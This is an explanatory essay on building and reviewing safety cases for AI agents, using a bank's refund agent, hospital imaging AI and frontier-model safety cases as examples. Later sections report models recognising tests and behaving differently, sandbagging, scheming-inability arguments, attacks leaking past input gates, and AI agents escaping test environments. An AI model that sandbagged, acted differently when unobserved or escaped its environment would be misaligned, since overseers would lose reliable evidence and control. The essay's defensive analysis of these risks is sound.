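An agent has no default safe state to stop in, so stopping it partway through a task can leave things worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose a travel agent built on a language model changes a flight by cancelling the old ticket and then buying a new one. If a monitor stops it between the two steps, the traveller has no seat. Buying the new ticket first would be safer, because an interruption would then leave the traveller with two tickets, and a person could cancel one. Withdrawing all the agent's permissions at once can also do harm, because the agent may need one of them to undo what it has started.

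Developers therefore have to decide for each step whether the system should finish the work, undo it or hand it over. The bank's refund is a single database operation, so it can't stop halfway. But the agent could reach its five-minute limit after paying the refund and before telling the customer. Ordinary software can then send a prewritten confirmation. If a person takes over instead, they need the original messages and a list of completed actions, because the agent's summary may contain the error that caused the problem.

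### When rejections overload people

Handing requests over to a person may be less safe than it looks, because staff may not have time for them. The bank's agent receives about 330 valid requests a day. If the gate wrongly rejects 1% of them, staff get about three a day. Suppose the bank introduces a new fee and the gate starts to reject 10% of valid requests, or 33 a day. If staff have time for 15, the queue grows by 18 customers a day and reaches 90 after five days. The bank may then be tempted to loosen the gate's threshold, which would let through more requests from outside the envelope just when the traffic has changed.

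Breast screening shows how AI can move work from one group of people to another. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a panel often arbitrates when they disagree. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI system. Ordinary readings by humans fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by about a third, but a clinic with few people qualified to arbitrate could end up with a longer queue. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports a similar problem in another screening programme. With a separate threshold for each device, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms, but the share of cases that needed a group discussion was still at least double the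 usual level.

Late failures waste more time than early rejections. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug et al., 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic. One algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck, and specialists then correct the outline. Their work took a median of 19 minutes with the algorithm's help and 44 minutes when it failed. The algorithm often ran for over an hour on very large images before failing, so staff would have finished sooner if the system had sent them those images at the start.

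The safety case should therefore state how much work the fallback can handle and what happens when there is more. The bank could tell customers that a reply will take until the next day, while keeping a separate line for urgent problems such as stolen cards.

### One odd request or a changed stream

Each rejected request needs a fallback, but the bank can infer little about the traffic as a whole from one rejection, because the gate will wrongly reject about one valid request in 100. If rejections become more frequent, something may have changed for many customers. The bank could count rejections each week, but it would like to know sooner. It could run an ordinary statistical test after every request, but repeated testing would eventually produce a false alarm by chance.

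SCOPE, the gate that combines a trained readout with a conformal threshold, includes a test designed for continuous checking. The bank chooses three numbers in advance:

- *e*, the highest rejection rate it expects from valid traffic;
- *p*₁, a higher rejection rate that would be a cause for concern;
- *α*, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm.

The evidence starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by *p*₁/*e*, and each acceptance multiplies it by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *e*). The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 1/*α*.

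In Li and colleagues' method, *e* is the false rejection budget plus 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of held-out requests. For the bank, that is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *α* = 0.05, each rejection multiplies the evidence by 4.55 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.961. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20.

To see why false alarms are rare, let *q* be the true probability of a rejection. The average multiplier is

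*q*(*p*₁/*e*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *e*)

If *q* equals *e*, the average simplifies to *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) = 1. If *q* is lower, the average is below 1. The evidence therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and plays games that are fair or worse. Ville's inequality implies that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching €20, however long they play. The bank can therefore check the evidence after every request without raising the probability of a false alarm above 5%.

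The speed of the alarm follows from the logarithms. A rejection adds ln 4.55 = 1.514 to the logarithm of the evidence, and an acceptance subtracts 0.040. If the true rejection rate rises to 10%, the average gain per request is

0.1 × 1.514 − 0.9 × 0.040 ≈ 0.115

The alarm goes off when the log of the evidence reaches ln 20 = 3.00. At an average gain of 0.115 per request, that takes 3.00/0.115 ≈ 26 requests. The true average is about 32, because the last rejection usually carries the evidence well past 20. At the bank, 32 requests is a few hours of traffic. Three rejections among the first 41 requests are enough to set off the alarm.

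### Making the test work on real traffic

The figure of 26 requests assumes that the change happens when the test begins. After 1,000 normal requests with a 1% rejection rate, the logarithm of the evidence has typically fallen to about −25. The test would then need about 240 more requests to detect a rise to 10%.

The bank could restart the test every morning, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm, so it could average up to 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, it could raise the alarm level from 20 to 7,300. Detecting a 10% rejection rate from a fresh start would then take about 77 requests, which is still less than a day's worth.

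The calculation treats any rejection rate above 1.1% as a sign of change, but customers ask the bank's agent for unsupported things every day. If the gate normally rejects 6% of traffic, the alarm will soon go off even though nothing has changed. The bank should therefore set *e* to the highest rejection rate it sees in normal traffic. With *e* = 0.06 and *p*₁ = 0.15, a rise to 15% would take about 58 requests to detect.

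The 5% limit on false alarms also fails if the gate's actual false rejection rate is above *e*. The chance of this is about one in three with the threshold at the 990th smallest score. Setting the threshold at the more cautious 995th makes it unlikely.

Repeated requests from one person can also set off the alarm. A frustrated customer who rewords the same question three times may produce three rejections in a row, so the bank should count only each customer's first request of the day. Li and colleagues tested their method on stored requests in shuffled order and warn that real traffic may change over time or in response to the gate's decisions.

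### Drift that the gate does not notice

The test uses only the gate's decisions, so it can't detect a change that leaves the rejection rate the same. In the SCOPE experiments, the readout accepted nearly all the unsupported banking requests that closely resembled supported ones, so the alarm went off in only 1% of those streams. By contrast, harmless paraphrases of supported requests set it off in 40% of streams.

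The test can still help when a gate misses most requests from outside the envelope. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, the gate still let most of the same requests through, but the test raised an alarm in 76% of streams.

The bank needs other measurements to detect changes that the gate misses. It can run the same 200 questions with known answers every night, which might reveal that the provider has changed the model. It can also track the number and size of refunds. Staff can check a random sample of accepted conversations, which could reveal that the agent is misreading the merged bank's fee records.

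An alarm should start an investigation, because the right response depends on the cause. If customers are asking about a new fee, the bank needs to test the agent on those questions and update the gate. If a trick is spreading online, the bank should suspend refunds first. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspending the system temporarily if safety is at risk, and planning how to return to the previous version. It also warns against retraining automatically after every shift. Retraining on traffic that includes a successful trick, for instance, could teach the gate to accept that trick.

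### Scanner and software changes in hospitals

Hospitals have begun to publish results from after deployment. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds with data mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

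The researchers reset the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the human reader's. The AI's rate then fell to 6.7% in the first service and 10% in the second, while the human rate was 4.7% in both. The second service still missed the target by about three points. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 both before and after deployment, so it did not reveal the problem.

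One likely cause was a newer mammography machine. In the study's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor, though these were different women. The team monitored the recall rate because finding out which cancers the AI had missed would take years. A high recall rate can show that a system flags too many people, but a system with a normal rate may still flag the wrong ones. The rates also varied a lot from week to week, which made gradual drift hard to see.

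At the Mayo Clinic, the weekly number of runs for a brain-imaging algorithm dropped to zero because someone had changed the text label on a type of scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. A monitor that checked only for wrong outputs would have missed this failure. The bank should therefore also raise an alarm if the gate suddenly accepts much less traffic, or none.

Cook and colleagues also found that the artery algorithm often failed on images from new photon-counting CT scanners. An investigation traced the failures to large images and thin slices. The team excluded images above 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres while it developed a new model. This narrowed the envelope without rejecting every image from the new scanners. The clinic's monitoring now raises an alert when an unfamiliar scanner model appears.

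Software updates can change results even if the machine stays the same. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, measured the stiffness of breast lumps in 385 patients with both the old and new versions of an ultrasound program. When models trained on data from the old version were given data from the new one, the AUC of two models rose, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while that of a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. Developers therefore can't assume that a better measurement will improve every model that uses it.

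The model itself can also change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammography system on the same 117,709 examinations. The share given the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among cancers found at screening, and from 25.2% to 31.4% among women whom radiologists had recalled but who turned out not to have cancer.

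The old version gave the highest score to 90 of 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, and the new version gave it to 89. A clinic that compared only these totals would have missed that 24 cancers lost the highest score and 23 gained it.

### Which changes reopen the safety case

A change to the system or its conditions of use can leave the safety case's claims without evidence. The table lists four such changes for the bank.

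| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What the bank should do before release |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Individual answers can change even if average accuracy rises | Run the full tests on both versions and compare the answers one by one |
| New tool | The agent can take actions and read text that the tests didn't include | Look for new hazards; test the tool when it works, fails or returns planted instructions |
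| New users | They may ask different questions or lose more from a mistake | Test a random sample of their requests and recalculate the possible losses |
| Wider envelope | No evidence covers the added conditions | Test the new conditions alone and combined with the old ones; retest the gate |

Some changes need less re-validation than others. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation*, which covers digital pathology tools, treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation. If a laboratory replaces a scanner with another of the same model, it can do a smaller check on colours and outputs. For the bank, the equivalent might be moving the same software to a new server. A provider's "minor" model update doesn't qualify for the smaller check, because the bank can't know how much the model has changed without testing it.

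*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind extended the argument to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit wasn't tied to anything measurable, which left the safety case without a clear end. Meanwhile, developers were working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack, such as awareness of its own situation, because those abilities also make it more useful.

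The reviewers ask for a list of events that trigger a new evaluation, a way to feed operating data back into the hazard record, and explicit conditions under which the safety case stops holding. For the bank, a near miss such as a refund that the server blocked at the last moment should go into the hazard record, even though no money was lost.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests linking performance indicators to the claims they support. Suppose the bank claims that fewer than 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and staff check a sample every week. If the results no longer support the claim, the bank should withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds. The agent can keep explaining fees if the evidence for the claim about fee explanations still holds.

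Some researchers want software to update part of the safety argument while the system runs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine test evidence with current conditions, such as light and rain, to recalculate confidence in a parking system's obstacle detector. They also use simulation records to adjust the limits of its ODD. People should review such limits before use because they can conflict. In the paper's sample output, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rain is below a certain level, with the other conditions the same. The two rules therefore conflict at 60 km/h in light rain.

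Failing to update a system can also be dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises developers to weigh this risk against the risk of updating, for instance when someone has found a critical flaw. If the bank learns of a trick that defeats its current model, waiting a month for full tests of the new one may be worse than switching early. Suspending refunds in the meantime would avoid both risks.

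### Planning changes in advance

Reopening the whole safety case for every improvement would be slow, so the FDA lets medical device manufacturers agree on some changes with it in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, which an August 2025 update keeps: the specific changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

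A plan can cover new makes, models or versions of the scanner that supplies the images. This could help with a device like Paige Prostate, whose original authorization named only one scanner. The device must stay within its intended use. Under the 2024 guidance, a plan should generally not change the indications for use, though adding a compatible device may be acceptable.

For each change, the manufacturer sets the pass mark before testing. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. A manufacturer that departs from the agreed method will probably need a new application.

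The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Without the first comparison, small losses could add up. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by five points even though each passed its test.

The guidance isn't binding and doesn't apply to banks, but the bank could write a similar plan. One entry might cover adding Portuguese, with the test requests, pass marks and rollback procedure set in advance. Opening the agent to business customers would need a new review because it would change who the system is for.

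### Widening the envelope from logged rejections

The gate's log shows which requests customers make that the agent can't yet accept. Suppose many of them are fee questions in Portuguese. The bank could use the log to widen the envelope as follows:

1. **Label a random sample of rejections.** Staff separate valid requests that the gate wrongly rejected from requests that are really outside the envelope. The first group calls for a better gate, not a wider envelope.
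2. **Define the new condition.** "Fee questions in Portuguese" is something software can check. "Reasonable requests that we now reject" isn't.
3. **Look for new hazards and set the pass marks.** Staff might find that one Portuguese word covers two kinds of fee.
4. **Run the agent silently.** A copy that can't reply or move money answers the logged requests, while staff serve the customers. Other staff then grade both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.
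5. **Add requests that the log lacks.** These include harmful requests, long conversations and tool failures. People who write in Portuguese to a service that doesn't support it may also differ from those who will write once it does.
6. **Rebuild and retest the gate.** It needs a new threshold from held-out Portuguese requests and a new measurement of the leak rate.
7. **Release in stages.** At first, the agent explains fees in Portuguese but can't refund them. Staff check random samples, and the bank withdraws the language if errors pass the preset limit.

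The checks in the last step can't rely on complaints. Suppose the agent gives 1,000 answers in Portuguese and 20 are wrong. If each affected customer has a 5% chance of complaining, the chance that nobody complains is 36% (0.95²⁰). If staff instead check 150 answers chosen at random, and recognise every error they see, the chance of finding none of the 20 is about 4%. Complaints are also biased, because a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to report it.

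*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* makes the same recommendation for systems that clear X-rays without a radiologist. Reports of harm are probably too rare to rely on, so it suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images that the AI called normal. The bank needs to check enough answers for each new condition. If staff check 300 answers and only six are in Portuguese, finding no errors is almost no evidence that the system is reliable in Portuguese.

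## Arguing a safety case that holds only inside the envelope

A safety case limited to an envelope still has to deal with inputs from outside it, because customers will send them. The bank wants to show that one version of its agent, running behind its gate, is safe enough for customers to use, and it supports this claim with four smaller ones.

| Claim | The bank's evidence | A possible defeater |
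|---|---|---|
| The agent is safe enough on requests inside the envelope | Tests on a random sample of valid requests | The model behaves differently outside tests |
| Requests from outside rarely get through | Leak rates for several kinds of outside request | A new trick spreads online |
| The fallbacks are safe | Staffing records; trials with urgent requests on a busy day | More requests arrive than staff can handle |
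| The envelope and the tests match real use | Staff labels on a random sample of logged requests | The bank merges with another whose records look different |

A defeater is a reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes defeaters in the argument, so that developers have to answer them. It also adds a "side-claim" wherever a step could fail, such as that the parts cover everything when a claim is split into parts, or that a test is realistic when its result replaces a claim about the real world.

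The bank's first three claims cover every request, because each request is either inside or outside the envelope and the gate either accepts or rejects it. The bank needs the fourth claim because it measured its rates on test requests, and real requests may differ.

One change, such as a new fee that the tests didn't include, can weaken all four claims at once.

### Calculating the expected harm

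Suppose customers send 1,000,000 requests, 5% of them from outside the envelope. A harm here is a lasting loss to a customer, such as a missed rent payment after a wrong explanation, so harms are much rarer than wrong answers. The expected number of harms from accepted requests is

*N*ᵢ(1 − *f*)*h*ᵢ + *N*ₒ*ℓh*ₒ

where *N*ᵢ and *N*ₒ are the numbers of requests inside and outside the envelope, *f* is the false rejection rate and *ℓ* is the leak rate. The harm rates *h*ᵢ and *h*ₒ are the shares of accepted requests that lead to harm.

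| | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Share accepted | 99% | 10% |
| Accepted requests | 940,500 | 5,000 |
| Harm rate | At most 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected harms | At most 9.4 | 50 |

The limit of 1 in 100,000 comes from applying the 3/*n* rule to 300,000 tests that produced no harm. About 0.5% of the accepted requests come from outside the envelope, but they account for 84% of the calculated total.

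Each percentage point of leak rate adds five harms, so outside requests cause fewer than 9.4 harms only if the leak rate is below about 1.9%. The bank could also reduce these harms by limiting what a leaked request can do. If tighter permissions reduced the outside harm rate to 1 in 1,000, the 5,000 leaked requests would cause about five harms, even if the gate did not improve.

Rejected requests can lead to harm too. The gate sends 9,500 valid requests and 45,000 from outside the envelope to the fallbacks. If 1 in 10,000 of these ends in harm, perhaps because a customer waits too long to report a stolen card, that adds about 5.5 harms.

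### Which figures are evidence

| Figure | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 requests | Forecast | Future demand; it only scales the result |
| 5% outside | Evidence, if staff labelled a random sample of requests | Customers keep asking for the same things |
| 1% false rejection rate | Evidence from held-out valid requests | New valid requests resemble the old ones |
| 10% leak rate | Evidence for the kinds of request in the test | Real outside requests have a similar mix |
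| Inside harm rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Evidence, with 95% confidence | Tests that represent real use; graders who notice every harm |
| Outside harm rate of 1 in 100 | Assumption | Nobody has measured it |

The largest part of the total therefore depends on the figure with the weakest support. The 50 is a guess that could be too high or too low, whereas the 9.4 is an upper limit, and the true value could be close to zero.

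The bank can replace the guess with a measurement by giving leaked requests to a copy of the agent that can't move real money. If 5 of 500 lead to a simulated harm, the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.3%. Requests outside the envelope would then contribute between 21 and 116 harms. If 10% of outside requests leak, the bank needs about 5,000 of them to get 500 leaked ones.

The safety case needs a harm rate measured on leaked requests, because the requests that get past a gate may be the most dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 outside requests are disguised attacks, 60% of these attacks get through, and one in five of those causes harm. Of the other 49,000 requests, 9% get through, and one in 1,000 of those causes harm. The total is about 124 harms. Multiplying the 50,000 requests by their average leak rate, and by the average harm rate if all of them got through, gives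 only about 25.

Establishing a low limit on the inside harm rate takes many tests. At 10,000 valid requests a month, 300,000 tests would use two and a half years of traffic, and the bank would probably replace the model before then. With 30,000 tests and no harms, the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the inside contribution could be as high as 94. That maximum is higher because the bank has less evidence, not because the agent is more dangerous. Graders' mistakes weaken the limit further. If graders notice only 80% of harms, 300,000 tests with no recorded harms support a limit of 1 in 80,000.

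Counting harms also gives them all equal weight, which hides rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would probably not appear in 300,000 tests, but it has a 61% chance of occurring at least once in 940,500 accepted requests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two non-AI examples of how much damage one approved change can do. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. An agent that updates shared software could cause such a loss on an ordinary request, but the bank's agent can't because the servers limit each refund.

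### How frontier AI safety cases describe their context

Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually limit their claims in ways other than by input range. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template with the UK AI Security Institute for arguing that a model cannot seriously help with cyberattacks. This is an "inability" argument, meaning that the model lacks the skill even without safeguards. If that is true, the developer doesn't need to restrict the inputs.

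The template narrows the claim by type of threat instead. Each threat has an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a data analyst with no security training looks for software flaws in a power network. Developers test the model on hacking exercises that stand in for the real task. They then argue that the model doesn't raise the analyst to the level of someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity.

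Goemans and colleagues leave the deployment context open in their template, but say that a real safety case must specify details such as whether the release is gradual or worldwide, and whether users download the model or reach it through the developer's servers. A developer can't effectively withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so the safety case for a downloadable model has to anticipate more future uses.

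Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro named a context, "internal deployment", but its reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the "model" came with tools and long-term memory. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

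*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a customer could reuse that safety case. In its example, the chief executive of RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people, wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software. DeepMind's argument depends on Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp would not get with the model. RobotCorp also wants to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold.

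The team therefore wrote a new safety case with an explicit "system-in-context":

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Inside the system | The configured agent and its permissions; checks on its code; changes that help the robots withstand bad code; monitoring for attacks on other company systems |
| Outside, but relied on | The original model as supplied; the internet; other company departments; laws and regulators |
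| Period | Three months |
| Change that ends approval | A new model version, which can't merge code until the company has validated it again |

The envelope covers more than permitted inputs and also gives the claim an end date. The team reached it by narrowing the proposal from general use throughout RobotCorp to coding by one product team. Even then, they lacked evidence that the new controls would work, so they changed the decision from deploying the agent to funding more controls and tests.

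Narrowing the safety case created a new problem, which the team left open. RobotCorp would bar its safety and cybersecurity staff from using the agent, but it might not notice if they used it anyway. A company can also narrow a safety case just to exclude awkward facts. One of the team's questions for reviewers is "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" The bank would fail this test if it removed Spanish from its envelope after bad results but still let Spanish speakers use the chat window without a reliable language check.

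Barrett and colleagues recommend that model developers supply "safety application conditions", as makers of railway components do. These are the assumptions under which a claim about the component holds, along with what the customer has to do to keep them true. For the bank, the developer might specify that the model's refusal rates apply only to inputs in 12 named languages, up to 50,000 tokens long, with the developer's filter switched on. The team says frontier developers don't currently give customers safety cases of this kind.

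Developers' general safety policies also leave assumptions unstated. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged in its policy that its protections against loss of control depend on assumptions, such as what the model is inclined to do, but it did not specify the assumptions behind particular protections. No policy set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The scores cover only published commitments, so the companies may do more in practice.

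This is partly because nobody has settled how to write these arguments. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that the field can't yet produce full and correct safety cases for frontier AI. Their list of open problems includes how to word the main claim and how far test results apply beyond the test.

### When the model can recognize a test

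The 300,000 clean tests are useful only if the agent treats customers as it treated the testers. If the model can tell a test from real use, it may behave better in tests because someone is watching, or worse because a simulated action has no consequences. The bank can't solve this by narrowing the envelope, as it might for language or context length, because every test differs from every real request in this respect.

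By 2025, researchers had evidence that models could sometimes tell when they were being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which frontier models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for agent transcripts. Anthropic also reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

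Li and colleagues built their own benchmark from 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model had the highest AUROC of that company's models.

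The researchers also found an acquisition shift in their own data. Every judge model rated real conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so the source of the transcripts could change the rankings. They developed a correction similar to ComBat. Because some groups of transcripts were small, the corrected value makes up only 10% of the final score. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 is for uncorrected scores.

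A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, provided the models answer honestly. They conclude that a safety case built on recognizable tests has to account for the possibility that the model will behave differently in real use.

The bank can't rule this out by reading what the agent writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in the hidden layers of each of six open models that distinguishes "a real user" from "an AI evaluator". At the best layer, it separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Some of that separation could reflect differences in style.

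Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote was always below 0.19, and in most models it was no stronger than for a random direction. When the researchers pushed the hidden values towards "evaluator", models mentioned testing more often, so the signal can influence the output. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

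Inability arguments are also weaker if a model can recognize tests, because it could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. The reviewers of DeepMind's 2025 safety case listed the lack of any proof against sandbagging as a major gap.

The bank can make its tests harder for the agent to recognize by replaying real customers' requests, with their real account records, to a copy of the agent that can't act. It should also compare the test results with live conversations. If staff check 3,000 randomly chosen live conversations and find three harms, something is wrong with the tests, because at a rate of 1 in 100,000 they should expect only 0.03. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since it would show only that the live rate is probably below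 about 1 in 1,000.

### Harms that no input envelope covers

The harm calculation treats requests as if customers sent them independently. An attacker who finds a working trick can raise the share of requests outside the envelope, the leak rate and the harm rate at once. If 200 people copy a trick that always gets through and always causes harm, they add 200 harms to a calculated total of about 59. The bank therefore has to base its argument about attackers on the most they could take, which depends on its permissions.

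Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model without any gate. The bank rents its model, so only the developer can prevent the theft. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on how fully they described their security. Amazon scored 74%, while xAI and Naver scored zero. No company proved in its published policy that its measures would meet its own standard.

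Harm can also occur before a model has any customers. Feakins and colleagues object that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model and neglect its training. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They point to established practice in which the safety argument covers a system's whole life. The works they cite include the BIG argument, a 2025 framework for AI safety cases that Habli co-wrote.

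Testing itself can be dangerous. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other systems. Barrett and colleagues cite one such incident, in which an OpenAI agent reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence of stealth and of the agent's awareness of its situation. An envelope for customers' requests would not have prevented the incident, because no customer was involved, so the developers needed a separate argument that the tests were safe to run.

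A model that explains a bank's fees correctly may also be able to find security flaws in a power network, even if the bank never uses that ability. The bank's tests would not reveal this, and the bank doesn't need to know it for its own decision. But the ability affects how much damage someone who stole the weights could do and how carefully the developer has to guard them. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, which would leave developers to show that their controls are strong enough.

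### What a narrow safety case can support

A narrow safety case can still be useful despite these failures. To decide whether its agent should answer questions about fees, the bank doesn't need to prove that nobody could ever misuse the underlying model. Other decisions need their own arguments, often from different organizations.

| Claim | Argument that could support it | Who has the evidence |
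|---|---|---|
| The agent is safe enough for the bank's customers | The envelope, gate, fallbacks and monitoring | The bank |
| Attackers can take little through the agent | Limits that the bank's servers enforce | The bank |
| A thief could not do severe harm with the model | Inability, or security that prevents the theft | The model's developer |
| Training and internal use are safe | Controls on the developer's own systems | The model's developer |
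| All uses of the model together are acceptable | An estimate of the total risk | The developer and regulators |

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that developers commit to writing safety cases at several stages of development and deployment. This would fill some of the gaps, because developers would have to justify training or internal use before they had a product to describe.

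The division of labor works only if somebody makes the other arguments. If the developer hasn't published one about theft, the bank should say that its safety case doesn't cover theft, instead of implying that the developer has dealt with it. A developer also can't combine a thousand customers' narrow safety cases into proof that its model is safe, because all of them might omit the same danger. Goemans and colleagues make the related point that risks may each be acceptable alone while their total is not. A thousand firms with the bank's figures would together expect about 59,000 harms, and one faulty model update could affect them all on the same day.

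### What a reviewer should ask to see

The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months. They recommend that reviewers work out how the system could cause harm, and which claims look weakest, before reading the developer's own analysis. Otherwise they may adopt its blind spots. For a case limited to an envelope, reviewers should ask for the following:

| Ask to see | What to check |
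|---|---|
| The decision that the safety case supports, and its definition of harm | Whether the acceptable number of harms was fixed before the tests |
| The exact system and its surroundings | Model version, instructions, tools and permissions; which parts the case relies on without testing |
| A random sample of recent inputs, labelled against the envelope | How many are outside; whether two people applying the written limits agree |
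| Test counts for inputs inside the envelope | How testers chose the inputs; results for each important group; harms that graders missed |
| Leak rates for each kind of outside input | Whether independent testers wrote some of them; what the system did with those that got through |
| Trials of each fallback | What happens when staff are busy or a task is half finished |
| Evidence on test recognition | Whether the model can tell the tests from real use; whether live results agree with test results |
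| A list of assumptions | How much the expected harm changes if each one is wrong, and who would notice |
| Unresolved defeaters | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why |
| An end date and a list of changes that reopen the case | Whether someone has the authority to stop the system |
| The harms that the case leaves out | Which other argument covers each one, or a plain statement that none does |

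A reviewer should also recalculate the total with less favorable figures. If the bank's leak rate were 20% and the outside harm rate 2%, the outside contribution would rise from 50 to 200.

Developers may have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that a developer should then say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outsiders inspect it.
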